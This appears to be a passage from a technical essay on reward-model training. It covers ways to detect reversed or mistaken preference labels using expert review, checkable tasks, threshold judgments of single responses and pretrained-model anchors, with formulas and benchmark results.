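Repeating questions also can't show whether an annotator's labels are reversed. An annotator who always picks the worse response is perfectly consistent, and Liu, Wang and colleagues exclude this case by modeling only careful answers and guesses. An expert can detect reversal by labeling fairly few pairs. In the example above, a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 60.7% of pairs and a fully reversed one on 39.3%, so about 57 pairs are enough to tell them apart.

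Monitoring effort through experts is much more expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that for three of four preference datasets, experts would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even with the best possible test. They point out that a company able to afford this could hire the experts to do the labeling, but would then need a way to assess them. Their comparison uses estimated preference probabilities and simulated answers, so it doesn't show how real annotators or experts would perform.

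Expert review is still the most direct way to get anchors for polished mistakes, because an expert with enough time can check the facts. On matters of taste, an expert's label is just another preference. This approach also works only if the expert judges by the intended standard and isn't misled by the same polish.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Arithmetic, code with tests and questions about a supplied document can help settle the direction because their correct answers don't depend on anyone's preference. Researchers who infer goals from behavior use a similar approach. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes how researchers observed people in tasks with known rewards to estimate how randomly they choose or what they wrongly believe. In another project, researchers used the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad to estimate drivers' skill.

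This method determines both the sign and the size of J for the tasks it covers. Extending the result to other tasks assumes that people make the same kinds of errors there, which is more plausible for the sign than for the size. An annotator who reliably marks the correct sum has evidently understood which button means "better", but may still be a poor judge of medical advice. The two responses in an anchor should be nearly identical apart from the error, or an annotator might reasonably prefer the wrong answer for its clearer explanation.

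Checkable tasks can also distinguish annotators who misread the instructions from those with opposite tastes, which repeated labels could not do. If 30% of annotators misread the instructions and mark the worse response, they will also mark the wrong sum. If they understand the instructions but have opposite tastes, they will mark the correct sum and still disagree with the other annotators on matters of taste. Developers would then have good reason to reverse the labels of those who misread the instructions and keep the labels of those with different tastes.

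### Judgments of single responses

Instead of comparing two responses, annotators can judge whether one response is good enough. Fang and colleagues prove what such judgments add in their model, where people's rewards for a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s > 0. The probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Comparisons alone leave the level and scale of these rewards open.

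Now suppose we also know the probabilities q₁ and q₂ that a response's reward exceeds two fixed thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

By the theorem, two distinct thresholds uniquely determine the mean and standard deviation of every response that can occur in the data. This fixes the level and scale of the rewards, provided the distribution is normal and the judgments correctly indicate whether the reward exceeds each threshold.

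The second condition also determines the direction. Suppose raters sort responses into bad, normal and good, but reverse the scale. The formulas then return the same standard deviation, but a mean of τ₁ + τ₂ − r instead of r. With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response with a true mean of 1.5 gets −0.5. Developers can't detect the error from these judgments alone, because the reversed answers fit another normal distribution perfectly. If the comparisons imply the opposite order, developers will see the conflict but still have to decide which set of labels to trust.

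Fang and colleagues also show that the errors in both estimated functions shrink as the smaller of the two datasets (comparisons or threshold judgments) grows. The rate depends on the number of text features and how smoothly the rewards vary with them. With ten features and a smoothness index of 2, halving the error would take about 128 times as much data. Language models use thousands of features, so the bound gives little practical assurance.

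The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on MultiPref and added threshold judgments from a strong reward model or one of two DeepSeek models. These judgments raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. RewardBench accuracy fell only slightly with half of the threshold labels. The gains were smaller or absent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where the version with labels from the smaller DeepSeek model scored 58.2%, against 59.3% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Part of the improvement may come from information about response quality in the stronger models' labels rather than from fixing the scale. Giving the same information to an ordinary reward model would help separate the two effects.

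### A pretrained model as the anchor

Using a language model's judgments as anchors is inexpensive and probably safe for determining the overall direction. A model trained on a large amount of human writing has learned what people usually mean by "helpful" or "correct", including many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. If the model is right on 80% of pairs, the labels are right on 70%, and their errors are independent, the model and the labels will agree on 62% of pairs. About 45 pairs would then be enough to detect a reversed dataset, such as one in which a software error swapped "chosen" and "rejected".

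Independence is much less likely for errors that annotators share, because the model learned from people and whatever persuades annotators may also sway its judgments. If the model got 80% of the polished pairs right, it would agree with the annotators on only 26% of them, and developers would see that something was wrong. If it was wrong as often as the annotators, it would agree with them on 82%, which developers could mistake for confirmation. Collecting more pairs would make that figure more precise without revealing the error.

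A model that has only been pretrained has some information independent of the annotators, because text written by specialists may correct errors that hurried annotators make. Later training on preference labels can bring those errors back in. If the model checks a response by running code or tracing a claim to its source, developers can verify the result instead of trusting the model's judgment.

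Developers can also test the model against anchors before relying on it. Horter and colleagues did something similar when they used a few labeled examples of each cognitive bias to correct their judge.
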